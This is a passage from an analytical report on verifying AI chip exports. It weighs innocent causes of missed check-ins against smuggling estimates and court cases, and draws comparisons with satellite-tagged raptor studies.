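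In two of Lablup's 17 failures, a machine lost its connection to a GPU, and in two more, a whole machine was unreachable. Those four failures are the most likely to have caused missed check-ins. With eight GPUs in each unreachable machine, they would have stopped 18 GPUs from reporting, or 3.6 percent of the cluster in under two months. But the sample is tiny, and Lablup put five of the 17 failures in a catch-all category.

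Meta's newer figures give a rough cross-check from a larger cluster. Kernel faults, system reboots and host maintenance normally stop a server's operating system and any reporting software running on it. Together they account for 119 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify, or about 18 percent. At 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day, about one server in seven would stop reporting for these reasons in a year. Most would soon resume, since a reboot usually cleared the kernel faults.

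It is harder to tell which network faults would stop a check-in. Lablup describes a cluster with physically separate networks for computation, storage and management. A bad cable on the computation network can halt a training run there without affecting a check-in sent over the management network. A new firewall rule can block the check-in without affecting training, so it wouldn't appear in a study of training failures. Failure studies therefore include many faults that wouldn't stop a check-in and omit some seemingly common causes of missed check-ins.

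### GPUs that disappear from their own servers

The closest published data to missed check-ins come from the GWDG, a computing center in Göttingen, Germany. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines what the center's monitoring system recorded when GPUs failed. Staff logged 69 GPU incidents between January 2025 and early February 2026. In 24 of them, a GPU had "fallen off the bus," meaning its server could no longer communicate with it, and staff listed three more GPUs as lost.

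The researchers had complete monitoring data for five such disappearances. Each time, some or all of the GPU's readings vanished at about the moment of failure, and the earlier readings gave no stable warning. The rest of the server can keep reporting in these cases, so BIS would see the same record as if someone had removed the board to sell it.

The GWDG study gives no rate because it doesn't report how many GPUs the incident log covers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Among 63,253 errors on 848 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs, 31 were cases of a GPU falling off the bus, or about 1.6 a year for every 100 GPUs. The share of GPUs affected may be lower, because the same machine can fail repeatedly. At the GWDG, all five fully recorded disappearances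 happened on two servers.

A provider could offer the driver's error code as evidence of a fault. Cui and colleagues explain that the driver logs this code when it can't reach the GPU, often because of a loose connection. Removing the board from a running server would presumably produce the same code, so the code would show when the GPU disappeared but not why. Later evidence is more useful, such as a valid reply from the same GPU after a reset, or the vendor's confirmation that it has received the board.

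Requiring an error code would also be unfair to some honest operators. In a more detailed count, Lablup identified 13 GPU hardware failures, three of which left no code. One GPU in the cluster spent weeks replacing defective memory rows with spares, at an accelerating pace, until its server stopped recognizing it. The driver never logged an error, and technicians replaced the GPU. The memory record would be much better evidence than a missing code, because it began weeks before the operator had a silence to explain.

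Logged dates also need some tolerance, because the GWDG's incident log sometimes gives the day staff noticed a failure instead of the day it happened. Two of the five disappearances took place on a Sunday but appear under Monday's date. In June 2025, an automatic check that ran every 30 minutes detected a missing GPU only many hours after its readings had stopped. An investigator who compared a repair log with the last heartbeat could mistake an ordinary delay for evidence of a false explanation.

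Complete records may be rarer than a regulator would expect. Bidollahkhani and colleagues obtained complete, aligned monitoring data for only 15 of the 69 GPU incidents. They were assembling a research dataset rather than answering a legal demand, so the incomplete data for the other 54 incidents don't show that evidence was unavailable. Still, the example in the last section assumed that four in five honest providers could produce a repair receipt, and nobody has tested that assumption.

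### From a reboot to a vendor repair

For a rule with a thirty-day grace period, the length of a failure matters more than the number of failures. On Delta, the expected time to return a failed server to service was 0.3 hours. Cui and colleagues put the availability of each GPU server at 99.5 percent, or seven minutes of downtime a day, cautiously assuming that every GPU error interrupts its server. One GPU fault, however, made a server unavailable for 23 hours, and recovery could take up to 48 hours when a reboot had to wait for other users' jobs to finish.

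More careful operators may also keep a repaired server out of use while they test it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes thousands of GPUs across several clusters, where a repaired server must undergo 2 to 2.5 hours of testing before it returns to use. Repairs there range from a software reboot to a power cycle or a handoff to the vendor. A check-in rule could count a server under test as present if the operator installs the reporting software before the test begins.

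Only the vendor handoff is likely to last for weeks, and it is the stage with the least data. *ReviveMoE* (2026), citing IBM's account of its own AI clusters, gives hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. It reports that many of these failures require vendor repair but doesn't give the number or the repair times. If one failure in ten took more than thirty days to fix, between 2.4 and 6 percent of the hardware would exceed the grace period each year. Avellar and Grunewald cite a much lower figure of 0.45 percent of GPUs physically replaced each year. Hardware trouble alone could therefore put the share of long lawful silences below the 1 percent in the last section's main example or above the 5 percent in its less favorable one.

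Replacement creates a further difficulty, because the new board has its own signing key and serial number. The server is soon running again, but BIS would see one chip go silent for good and an unfamiliar one appear. A vendor's document listing both serial numbers would connect them. Without it, a smuggler could pass off a diverted chip as a replaced one, and an honest operator might have no way to prove that a chip was replaced.

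Failures also cluster in particular machines. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, although some of those decisions were precautionary. On Delta, a single GPU produced 99 percent of one type of memory error. When a chip with a long fault history stops reporting, an innocent explanation is more likely than the fleet average would suggest. The lack of such a history is weaker evidence that a chip has not failed, since the GPUs in Göttingen gave so little warning.

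### Outages that silence a rack or a whole site

One network fault can silence many working chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), citing production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that each month 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their rack switches fail, and 0.051 percent of the switches have critical errors or crash. Over a year, that is about 0.7 percent of links and 0.6 percent of switches. A failed switch can cut off every server in a rack, though Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that one failure does not disconnect it. Cheaper data centers may not have that protection.

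Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) finds that site-wide outages per data center have fallen for a fifth consecutive year, though more slowly than before. Fewer than half of the operators in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) reported an outage in the past three years, and power problems remained the leading cause of serious ones. If the risk were the same every year, fewer than about one operator in five would have an outage in a given year. The company's press release, *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), adds that failures of outside power, networks and cloud services are playing a larger role. Regulators could ask an electricity company or network carrier to confirm such failures independently.

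Delta had eight system-wide outages in the 855 days. Three were caused by network problems, two by file system problems, two by maintenance, and one by a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None resulted from a GPU failure. A regulator that used GPU reliability alone to estimate how often lawful chips stop reporting would have missed all eight outages, several of which could have stopped much of the machine from reporting at once.

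Data center outages can last from hours to weeks. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline, and some remained unavailable for weeks. In October, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for much of a day. Chips in a building like the one in Daejeon could stay silent past a thirty-day grace period through no fault of their owner. A failure like Amazon's would probably end well within that period, but if the check-in service ran in the affected region, healthy chips in many countries could stop reporting.

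### Updates, certificates and missing agents

Maintenance often interrupts AI hardware. *TrainMover* (2024) attributes this partly to the newness of the equipment, which needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and updates to firmware and drivers. During the Llama 3 run, automated maintenance such as firmware and operating-system upgrades stopped training at least once a day. Such an update should silence a server only briefly, unless it removes the reporting agent or installs a driver that doesn't work with the agent.

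The operator usually knows about an update in advance, so its work order will be dated before the chip goes silent. A work order is therefore better evidence than an explanation written after a letter from BIS. But it shows only that someone planned the work, and a smuggler could schedule maintenance for the day of the theft. The operator would still have to restore contact afterward.

Digital certificates can fail without any fault in the chip. A certificate links a signing key to the party that vouches for it and normally has an expiry date. If an operator or the verification service lets one lapse, the service may reject the chip's replies even though they are correct and signed. A lapse in one server's certificate would affect that server, while one higher in the certificate chain could affect every chip that depends on it. The expiry date is easy to check, and renewing the certificate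 should restore contact within minutes if the chip is still there.

Failures of the verification service should be the easiest to recognize, because chips belonging to unrelated owners would stop checking in at once. The service's downtime log is good evidence only if the company running the service doesn't have sole control of the log. A rule would also need to pause the grace period while the service is down, since chip operators can't fix the outage themselves.

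No published figures show how often any of these software lapses causes a missed check-in. A missing agent is the most worrying lapse for a regulator because it can last indefinitely without inconveniencing the owner. An owner has a reason to fix a broken GPU because it earns nothing while it is down, but a working GPU that has stopped reporting earns as much as before. An honest but inattentive company may therefore not notice the lapse until it receives a warning.

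### Chips with no power or no connection

The largest documented group of chips unable to check in was in storage. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, according to two people familiar with the matter. Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that some shipments later went through, but most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them.

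That stockpile is about six times the number of GPUs that NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers, and it is larger than the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If a rule required a first check-in within thirty days of export, one government's import policy could leave more lawful chips silent than were smuggled in those two years. Counting the thirty days from installation would avoid this, but an owner could then postpone the deadline by claiming that it hadn't installed the chip yet.

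Storage is also a weak excuse because it is hard to verify. Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks based on signal delay offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. Unpowered chips send no signals, so a full crate and an empty one produce the same record. A warehouse receipt shows only what arrived, so officials would have to check serial numbers to learn what is still there. The same is true of chips delivered to a data center that is waiting for electricity, although a letter from the electricity company could at least confirm the delay.

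Retired chips never check in again, and neither do many chips that were sold for parts or returned to a vendor. A certificate of destruction with serial numbers could close such a case, but anyone can write one, so its value depends on who issued it. Resale is more complicated because the chip may still work for its new owner. If the export authorization covers the buyer, failing to enroll the chip under its new owner is a paperwork problem. Otherwise, the sale is diversion, even if the seller acted openly and has an invoice.

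Some lawful owners disconnect their chips on purpose. They may keep a cluster air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, for sensitive work. Other owners have internet access but block outside monitoring, either for security or because they believe local data law forbids sending information about their machines abroad. All the chips in either kind of cluster would be silent together and stay silent. No survey found so far counts these clusters, and their share could differ greatly between a commercial cloud company and a defense ministry.

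*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, counts chips that have never reported or have stopped reporting as suspicious, and suggests that regulators could use such signals to focus their investigations. That is reasonable for an ordinary data center, but chips in an air-gapped one are silent by design, so their silence is almost no evidence of diversion. The paper also mentions possibly disabling chips whose location nobody can verify, which would shut down every air-gapped cluster without an exemption. An authorization could instead require the owners of these clusters to declare the air gap beforehand and accept visits, or let an inspector collect signed replies on site.

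### The causes compared

The table gives the best available figure for each cause. The rates use different units, so they can't simply be added together.

| Cause of silence | How common | How long | Chips silenced together | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU falls off the bus | Cui and colleagues: about 1.6 events a year per 100 GPUs | Often under an hour, sometimes days | One, then the whole server during a reboot | Driver log and a later reply from the same GPU |
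| Server crash, reboot or maintenance | About one server in seven a year, from Meta's figures | Usually minutes or hours | One server, often eight GPUs | System log or an earlier work order |
| Vendor repair or replacement | *ReviveMoE*: 2 to 5 percent of hardware fails each month, and many failures need a vendor | No published range; permanent for a replaced board | One board or server | Vendor's confirmation with serial numbers |
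| Failed link or rack switch | *The Ghost in the Datacenter*: about 0.7 percent of links and 0.6 percent of switches a year | No figure | A server or a rack | Switch log |
| Site outage | Uptime Institute: fewer than half of operators in three years | Hours to weeks | A building or a region | Statement from the power company or carrier |
| Expired certificate or missing agent | No figure | Until someone fixes it | One server, or all chips sharing a certificate | Certificate dates and a valid reply after the fix |
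| Failure of the verification service | No figure | No figure | Potentially every enrolled chip | Independent downtime log |
| Storage or a site without power | AsiaOne: about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong | Until approval or electricity arrives | A whole shipment | Physical count of serial numbers |
| Retirement or resale | No figure | Permanent, unless a buyer enrolls the chip | One board to a whole hall | Disposal record or the buyer's confirmation |
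| Air-gapped or blocked cluster | No figure | Usually permanent | The whole cluster | Prior declaration and a site visit |

Even the better hardware studies don't report what proportion of lawful chips lose contact for one day, one week or thirty days. They count errors or interrupted jobs and seldom follow a particular chip until it reconnects. They also come mostly from supercomputer centers and large AI developers, which have specialists to repair their machines. A small cloud company in a region with frequent power cuts could lose contact with a much larger share of its chips.

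NVIDIA is in the best position to fill the gap. It could use the last-seen times in Fleet Intelligence to publish how many enrolled chips go silent for each length of time and how many later start reporting again. Because the total would include any diverted chips, it would be an upper limit on how many lawful enrolled chips go silent. If 0.5 percent of enrolled chips stayed silent for thirty days in a year, lawful chips that did so could make up at most 0.5 percent of those enrolled. BIS would still need a separate count for chips that never enrolled, beginning with those in warehouses.

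## What diverted chips did, in court cases and smuggling estimates

Several researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers take into China, and a regulator can start from these estimates when setting a prior probability that a silent chip was diverted. Criminal cases add detail about when smuggled chips left their lawful owners, which determines whether a check-in system would ever have received a signal from them.

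### Where the 450,000 figure comes from

Tavenner doesn't name a source for the estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The report's median estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a similar figure, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents rather than chips. H100-equivalents measure computing power, and one newer B200 chip counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk's figure corresponds to about 378,000 chips. Epoch's own median, converted to H100-equivalents, is 663,000.

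Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. The first starts with diversion outside China. Epoch AI listed public allegations from indictments and news reports, covering about 157,000 chips. It discounted the list for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected schemes. Its median detection rate is 25 percent, so each remaining chip counts as four. At a rate of 10 percent, each would count as ten, and at 80 percent, as 1.25.

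Nobody has measured the rate at which authorities detect chip smuggling. To estimate it, Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, about 33 percent. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but the analogy with tax evasion influences the final number more than any single court case does.

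The second estimate starts with resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal, so journalists can find the sellers. It multiplies the number of vendors in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sells a year (between about 200 and 12,000). The method follows an earlier model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

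The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method 700,000. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and five cases appear on both lists. One new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced the $2.5 billion server case in March 2026.

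These figures cover only chips that physically enter China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Those chips would also count as diverted, so the total for all destinations must be somewhat higher.

### From a number of chips to a prior

Turning the smuggling estimate into a prior requires a count of comparable exports, and no public count exists. The nearest substitute is an Epoch AI figure, cited by ChinaTalk, of 20 million H100-equivalents for all the computing power that leading chip designers have supplied. By that estimate, smuggled chips make up about 3.3 percent of this total.

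The 20 million chips include some that never left the United States, so the figure is too large a denominator for an export rule. The table shows how the posterior changes if the denominator is 10 million or 5 million, both of which are assumptions. The posteriors use the earlier likelihood ratio of 80 for thirty days of silence.

| Comparable exports, in H100-equivalents | Low smuggling estimate (294,000) | Median (663,000) | High (1,593,000) |
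|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Prior 1.5%, posterior 54% | Prior 3.3%, posterior 73% | Prior 8%, posterior 87% |
| 10 million | Prior 2.9%, posterior 71% | Prior 6.6%, posterior 85% | Prior 16%, posterior 94% |
| 5 million | Prior 5.9%, posterior 83% | Prior 13%, posterior 92% | Prior 32%, posterior 97% |

If 5 percent of lawful chips went silent for thirty days instead of 1 percent, the median estimate in the top row would give a posterior of only 35 percent. The priors are also rough. They compare two years of smuggling with a stock that took longer to build, whereas the earlier example used a yearly rate. They also measure computing power, while a check-in rule applies to individual chips. Smuggled chips average about 1.4 H100-equivalents each, so if the average chip in the stock is less powerful, smuggled chips make up a smaller share of chips than of computing power.

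The choice of country changes the prior even more. Suppose comparable exports total 10 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of them go to one region, and two-thirds of the smuggled chips pass through it. The prior would be about 44 percent in that region and 2.5 percent everywhere else.

A prior of 44 percent would be unfair to most buyers there, because known diversion is heavily concentrated. Two entries on Epoch AI's list, the $2.5 billion case and a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed, account for more than four-fifths of the alleged chips. The typical buyer probably diverts nothing, while a few divert a large share of what they purchase, so evidence about the individual buyer is more useful than a regional average. One such piece of evidence is whether the buyer has enough space and electricity for what it ordered. In the $2.5 billion case, prosecutors say the buyer could not have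 stored or used the servers it was purchasing.

Even the evidence about a single buyer, Megaspeed, is uncertain. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but NVIDIA cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed diverted all of the difference, it diverted about 37 percent of its imports, but Epoch AI's model also allows for no diversion. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, published by Fortune, reports the explanation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that NVIDIA had not developed evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. NVIDIA therefore treated an unanswered question as enough reason to stop selling, a decision that requires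 much less certainty than a finding of guilt.

### The $2.5 billion server case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Steven Chang, and outside broker Willy Sun (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The company is not a defendant.

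Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1," order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repackaged them for shipment to China. On this account, the servers were diverted just after they reached Company-1, which its own paperwork named as the end user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

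The department also alleges that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, after the real ones had allegedly gone. In December, Sun and others allegedly prepared replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them.

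The department did not say in its release what first alerted investigators. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large, so the case against them is still unproven.

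Under a check-in rule, these servers would probably have appeared as never activated. A replica can pass for a server in a count, but it can't check in because it has no key to sign a random number. If the rule had required a first check-in within thirty days of delivery, thousands of chips would have missed the deadline.

Company-1 could still have said that the servers were in storage, since it was supposedly keeping them in a rented warehouse. The same explanation is apparently true of the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Counting serial numbers may therefore not settle whether chips are really in storage. Inspectors could choose a sample themselves, connect it to power and collect signed replies from the chips on the spot.

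On 8 December 2026, prosecutors extended the case to Megaspeed with a superseding indictment that added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, as the Justice Department announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The department alleges that Shao used several companies as a front for orders that were really for Megaspeed and customers in China (AFP, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Shao is a fugitive.

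Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. In that version of the scheme, the lawful chain breaks at the order, before any server has moved. The servers would again probably appear as never activated, but BIS would send its first letter to the Japanese company, and a rule that applied only to the registered buyer would miss Megaspeed.

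### Tampa, Los Angeles and Houston

EconoTimes summarizes three smaller prosecutions in which chips left the lawful supply chain at different points. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor had never completed a real-estate deal but bought GPUs that were bound for China. Epoch AI attributes 400 older A100 chips to this case. The chips left the lawful chain when a front company bought them, so the sale could have looked like an ordinary domestic one.

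The Los Angeles case involves ALX Solutions and shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not need a license at the time, so the paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left the United States. The alleged diversion came after export, when the goods were supposed to have reached their destination. Epoch AI lists about 1,600 chips under ALX Solutions. The November 2026 licensing rule, which exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, may discourage this route. If it does, a prior based on the 2024 and 2025 cases would be too high for future shipments.

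Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at an American warehouse disguised NVIDIA products as those of a nonexistent brand, which would mean the goods left the lawful supply chain before export. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100 chips to Hao Global, a company in that case, and says a plea deal supports the belief that the chips reached China.

The Tampa and Houston cases show a gap in any rule that applies only to exported chips. A chip sold to an American front company has no foreign site to report from, and if its export never appears in official records, nobody expects it to check in. Comparing sales with enrollments would reveal the missing chip only if it included domestic sales.

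Some smuggling attempts fail before any chip can stop reporting. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an alleged plan to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. NVIDIA told CRN that the would-be buyers failed its checks and that it supplied them with no GPUs. Epoch AI excludes known failed attempts from its list.

In other cases, only part of a shipment reaches China. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that smugglers got 74 of 130 servers into China, EconoTimes reports. The other 56 might also have stopped reporting, and whether they count as diverted depends on what their authorization allowed.

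### The records these cases would have left

The records in the table are inferences about what check-ins would most likely have shown if a rule had required the chips to check in from the time of sale. The alleged diversions in the server case took place in 2024 and 2025, before Fleet Intelligence was generally available.

| Case | Where the chips left the lawful chain | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
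| Company-1 (alleged; one defendant has pleaded guilty) | After delivery to the supposed end user | Never activated, but made to look compliant at inspections |
| Orders for Megaspeed (alleged) | When someone ordered in another company's name | Never activated by the named buyer |
| Tampa (allegations as EconoTimes reports them) | At purchase by a front company | Never activated, or no check-in expected |
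| Los Angeles (allegations as EconoTimes reports them) | After export to a transit country | Never activated |
| Houston (allegations, with a plea deal covering some chips) | In an American warehouse | Never activated, or no check-in expected |

The same pattern appears outside court. Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smuggling usually starts with a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally. The company relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A duty to explain would then let BIS easily win a case against a company that no longer exists, but BIS would recover neither the chips nor a fine. BIS could still question the seller, though the seller may know little. Huang testified that diversion probably happens at the level of NVIDIA's "customer's customer's customer," according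 to Oreskovic.

None of the five cases clearly involves a chip that reported from its licensed site and then stopped. One possible example is a $120 million order on Epoch AI's list, arranged by a broker who goes by William. Because the order was so large, NVIDIA required an on-site visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. If the broker had the servers running for the visit and moved them afterward, they would have reported at first and then stopped reporting.

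There is no clear example of a chip reporting from the wrong place either. The closest is a tactic Reuters uncovered, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), in which American authorities secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. Those trackers could report from China, but the chips beside them would still be switched off in their boxes.

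People have apparently made missing equipment look present outside the server case too. In 2025 testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers used false serial numbers to prepare for inspections. A check-in rule would make this harder unless smugglers also learned to fake the replies.

### Two kinds of silence, two probabilities

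If most diverted chips never check in, a single probability of diversion for all silent chips is misleading. Suppose smugglers divert 300 of 10,000 exported chips, a prior of 3 percent. Of these, 285 never check in, and 15 report for a while before going silent. Among the 9,700 lawful chips, suppose 10 percent miss the deadline for a first check-in because they are in storage or nobody has enrolled them. Of the lawful chips that meet the deadline, 1 percent later go silent for thirty days.

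| Record | Diverted chips | Lawful chips | Probability of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checked in | 285 | 970 | 23% |
| Reported, then silent for thirty days | 15 | 87 | 15% |

Both figures are far below the 62 percent in the earlier example, where 80 percent of diverted chips fell into the same group as the lawful chips that had gone silent. The first would rise to 75 percent if only 1 percent of lawful chips missed their first deadline, but the second would hardly change. BIS could therefore learn much more from a missed first check-in if it made enrollment simple and had owners declare stored chips in advance. There is less reason to suspect a chip that goes silent after months of reporting from its licensed site than the smuggling totals might suggest.

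The split between 285 and 15 is a guess, and prosecutions are a poor basis for refining it. According to Tavenner's interview, BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. These methods are well suited to finding large orders by implausible buyers, but are less likely to catch a technician who removes two working boards from a data center and reports them as broken. That would leave the kind of record that the known cases lack.

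Some sales are small. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six chips and cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors in China, many with only dozens of chips to sell. Some of those chips may have come from the large schemes. If many came from working servers instead, more diverted chips would belong in the table's second row, which covers chips that reported and then went silent. If that row had 60 diverted chips rather than 15, the probability that such a chip was diverted would be about 41 percent.

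## What other tracking systems show about lost signals and missed inventories

Nobody has traced a sample of AI chips that stopped reporting, but researchers and auditors have done similar work on birds that carry satellite tags, fishing vessels that broadcast their positions, and American weapons in Ukraine whose serial numbers officials must check every year. In each case, they had to work out how many of the lost signals or missed inventories had innocent explanations.

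### Golden eagles over grouse moors

From 2004, Scottish conservation groups fitted satellite tags to golden eagle chicks, mainly to learn where young birds go before they settle to breed. Some of the tags suddenly stopped transmitting on or near grouse moors, uplands where estates burn heather and control predators to raise red grouse for shooting. Earlier research had linked the illegal killing of eagles to regions where this kind of shooting predominates. The Scottish Government asked for a review, and Whitfield and Fielding (2017), in *Analyses of the fates of satellite tracked golden eagles in Scotland*, traced what had happened to 131 birds.

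The tags sent engineering data along with locations, and these data usually gave some warning before a tag failed. If a bird died naturally or lost its tag, the tag typically kept transmitting from one spot, where searchers could find it. Whitfield and Fielding classed a tag as "stopped no malfunction," the suspicious category, only if it stopped abruptly, its data gave no warning, and searchers found neither bird nor tag around the last location. Searchers had reason to be thorough because the tags were expensive and could be refurbished and reused. Of the 131 birds, 41 fell into this category. Another 10 had died naturally, and physical evidence indicated that people had killed five.

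The main innocent explanation is that a tag broke too suddenly to send a warning. To find out how often that happens, the two researchers asked colleagues abroad for unpublished data on the same model of tag. In a large sample of American golden eagles, about 2 percent of tags stopped without warning, and the comparable Scottish rate was about 25 times higher. Recognizable malfunctions affected about 2 percent of tags in both countries, so Scottish weather and careless fitting are unlikely to explain the difference. At the American rate, about three of the 131 birds' tags would have stopped suddenly for innocent reasons. That would leave 38 of the 41 to explain, although nobody could identify which ones they were.

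Whitfield and Fielding also sent the manufacturer the engineering data for ten randomly chosen tags, without their own verdicts. The manufacturer reached the same verdict on all ten. This is weaker evidence than the American comparison because the sample was small, the manufacturer had a reason to call its tags reliable, and engineering data can't reveal a failure that gives no warning.

The location test is the most useful part of the study for a regulator. Tags will fail most often where eagles spend most of their time, so a cluster of failures proves little by itself. The researchers therefore drew random last locations from the half million places where the tagged birds had actually been, and compared how far apart these were with the spacing of the real last locations. In one set of simulations, the distance to a neighboring point averaged about 20 kilometers for the random locations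 and 12 kilometers for the suspicious ones. Tags that had stopped for ordinary reasons showed no such clustering. The clustering remained when the researchers assumed that up to 20 of the 33 sudden stops in the test were malfunctions.

Most of the clusters were in the central and eastern Highlands, on or near some grouse moors but not others. The losses showed no connection with wind farms, the other suspected cause.

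Separate records supported the finding. The suspicious tags stopped transmitting significantly closer to recent, known incidents of persecution than other tags did. Four of the five killed eagles had died of poison while their tags kept transmitting. Someone had apparently moved the fifth at night, and searchers found it beside a main road with two broken legs. Another tag turned up under a roost with its harness cut and a stab mark in its casing. People were clearly killing tagged eagles, but these cases came to light only because the killers had failed to stop the tags from transmitting.

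Whitfield and Fielding concluded that a relatively large number of the birds "were probably killed," but acknowledged that a few tags might have failed. Press coverage was less careful. BBC News' *One in three tagged golden eagles died 'suspiciously' in Scotland* reported that scientists had ruled out the tags as a cause, and The Independent quoted conservationists who called the study "irrefutable evidence" of organized crime.

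### Hen harriers and the gamekeepers' complaint

*Patterns of satellite tagged hen harrier disappearances suggest widespread illegal killing* (Murgatroyd, Redpath and colleagues, 2019) applied the same classes to 58 hen harriers from northern England, southern Scotland and the Isle of Man. Hen harriers are protected birds of prey that eat grouse. By October 2017, seven were still alive and transmitting, five had died naturally, four showed direct evidence of illegal killing, and four had tags that malfunctioned. The other 38, or 66 percent, had vanished without explanation.

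To identify malfunctions, the researchers plotted each tag's battery voltage, temperature, the time between recorded locations, and how far the bird appeared to travel each day. They classified 7 percent of the tags as failures, close to the 6 percent in another study that used the same type of tag on a related species. Two of the birds with failed tags were later seen alive, but nobody saw any of the 38 again.

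These tags switched on for about eight hours and then off for 48, so a tag's last signal could come days before the bird disappeared. The team therefore studied each bird's last week instead of its last location. Locations from a bird's last week made up 2 percent of those recorded in map squares without grouse moor and 20 percent in squares half covered by it. The researchers argued that starvation, predators and wind turbines couldn't explain the difference, partly because searchers would have recovered some of the tags if those had been the causes.

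The baseline for harriers is weaker than the one for eagles, because the paper doesn't give a separate rate of sudden, unexplained stops in places where nobody kills the birds. The 6 percent figure is useful only for checking how many failures the researchers recognized. They acknowledge that some of the 38 tags may have failed innocently, and argue that such mistakes would only add noise and make their estimates conservative. If tags fail at random across the landscape, that is true of the estimated link with grouse moors, but every misclassified failure still makes the estimated number of killings too high.

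The comparison with survival elsewhere also can't independently confirm that the missing birds died. Only 17 percent of the tagged harriers survived their first year, against 36 to 54 percent in earlier studies of Scottish birds, but the 17 percent figure counts disappearances as deaths. Hayward, an investigator at the bird charity RSPB, writes that a later study built on this one and pointed to the same cause. The RSPB campaigns on the issue, and one of its scientists co-wrote the 2019 paper.

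The people under suspicion objected most strongly when campaigners applied such findings to individual cases. After a golden eagle called Fred disappeared, the Scottish Gamekeepers Association complained that "serious allegations" were being made against a whole community based on media speculation, and wanted the full evidence to go to the police. In *Golden eagle Fred makes it to First Minister's Questions in Scottish Parliament*, the campaign group Raptor Persecution UK replied that the circumstances were highly suspicious and cited the national finding that almost a third of tagged eagles had vanished.

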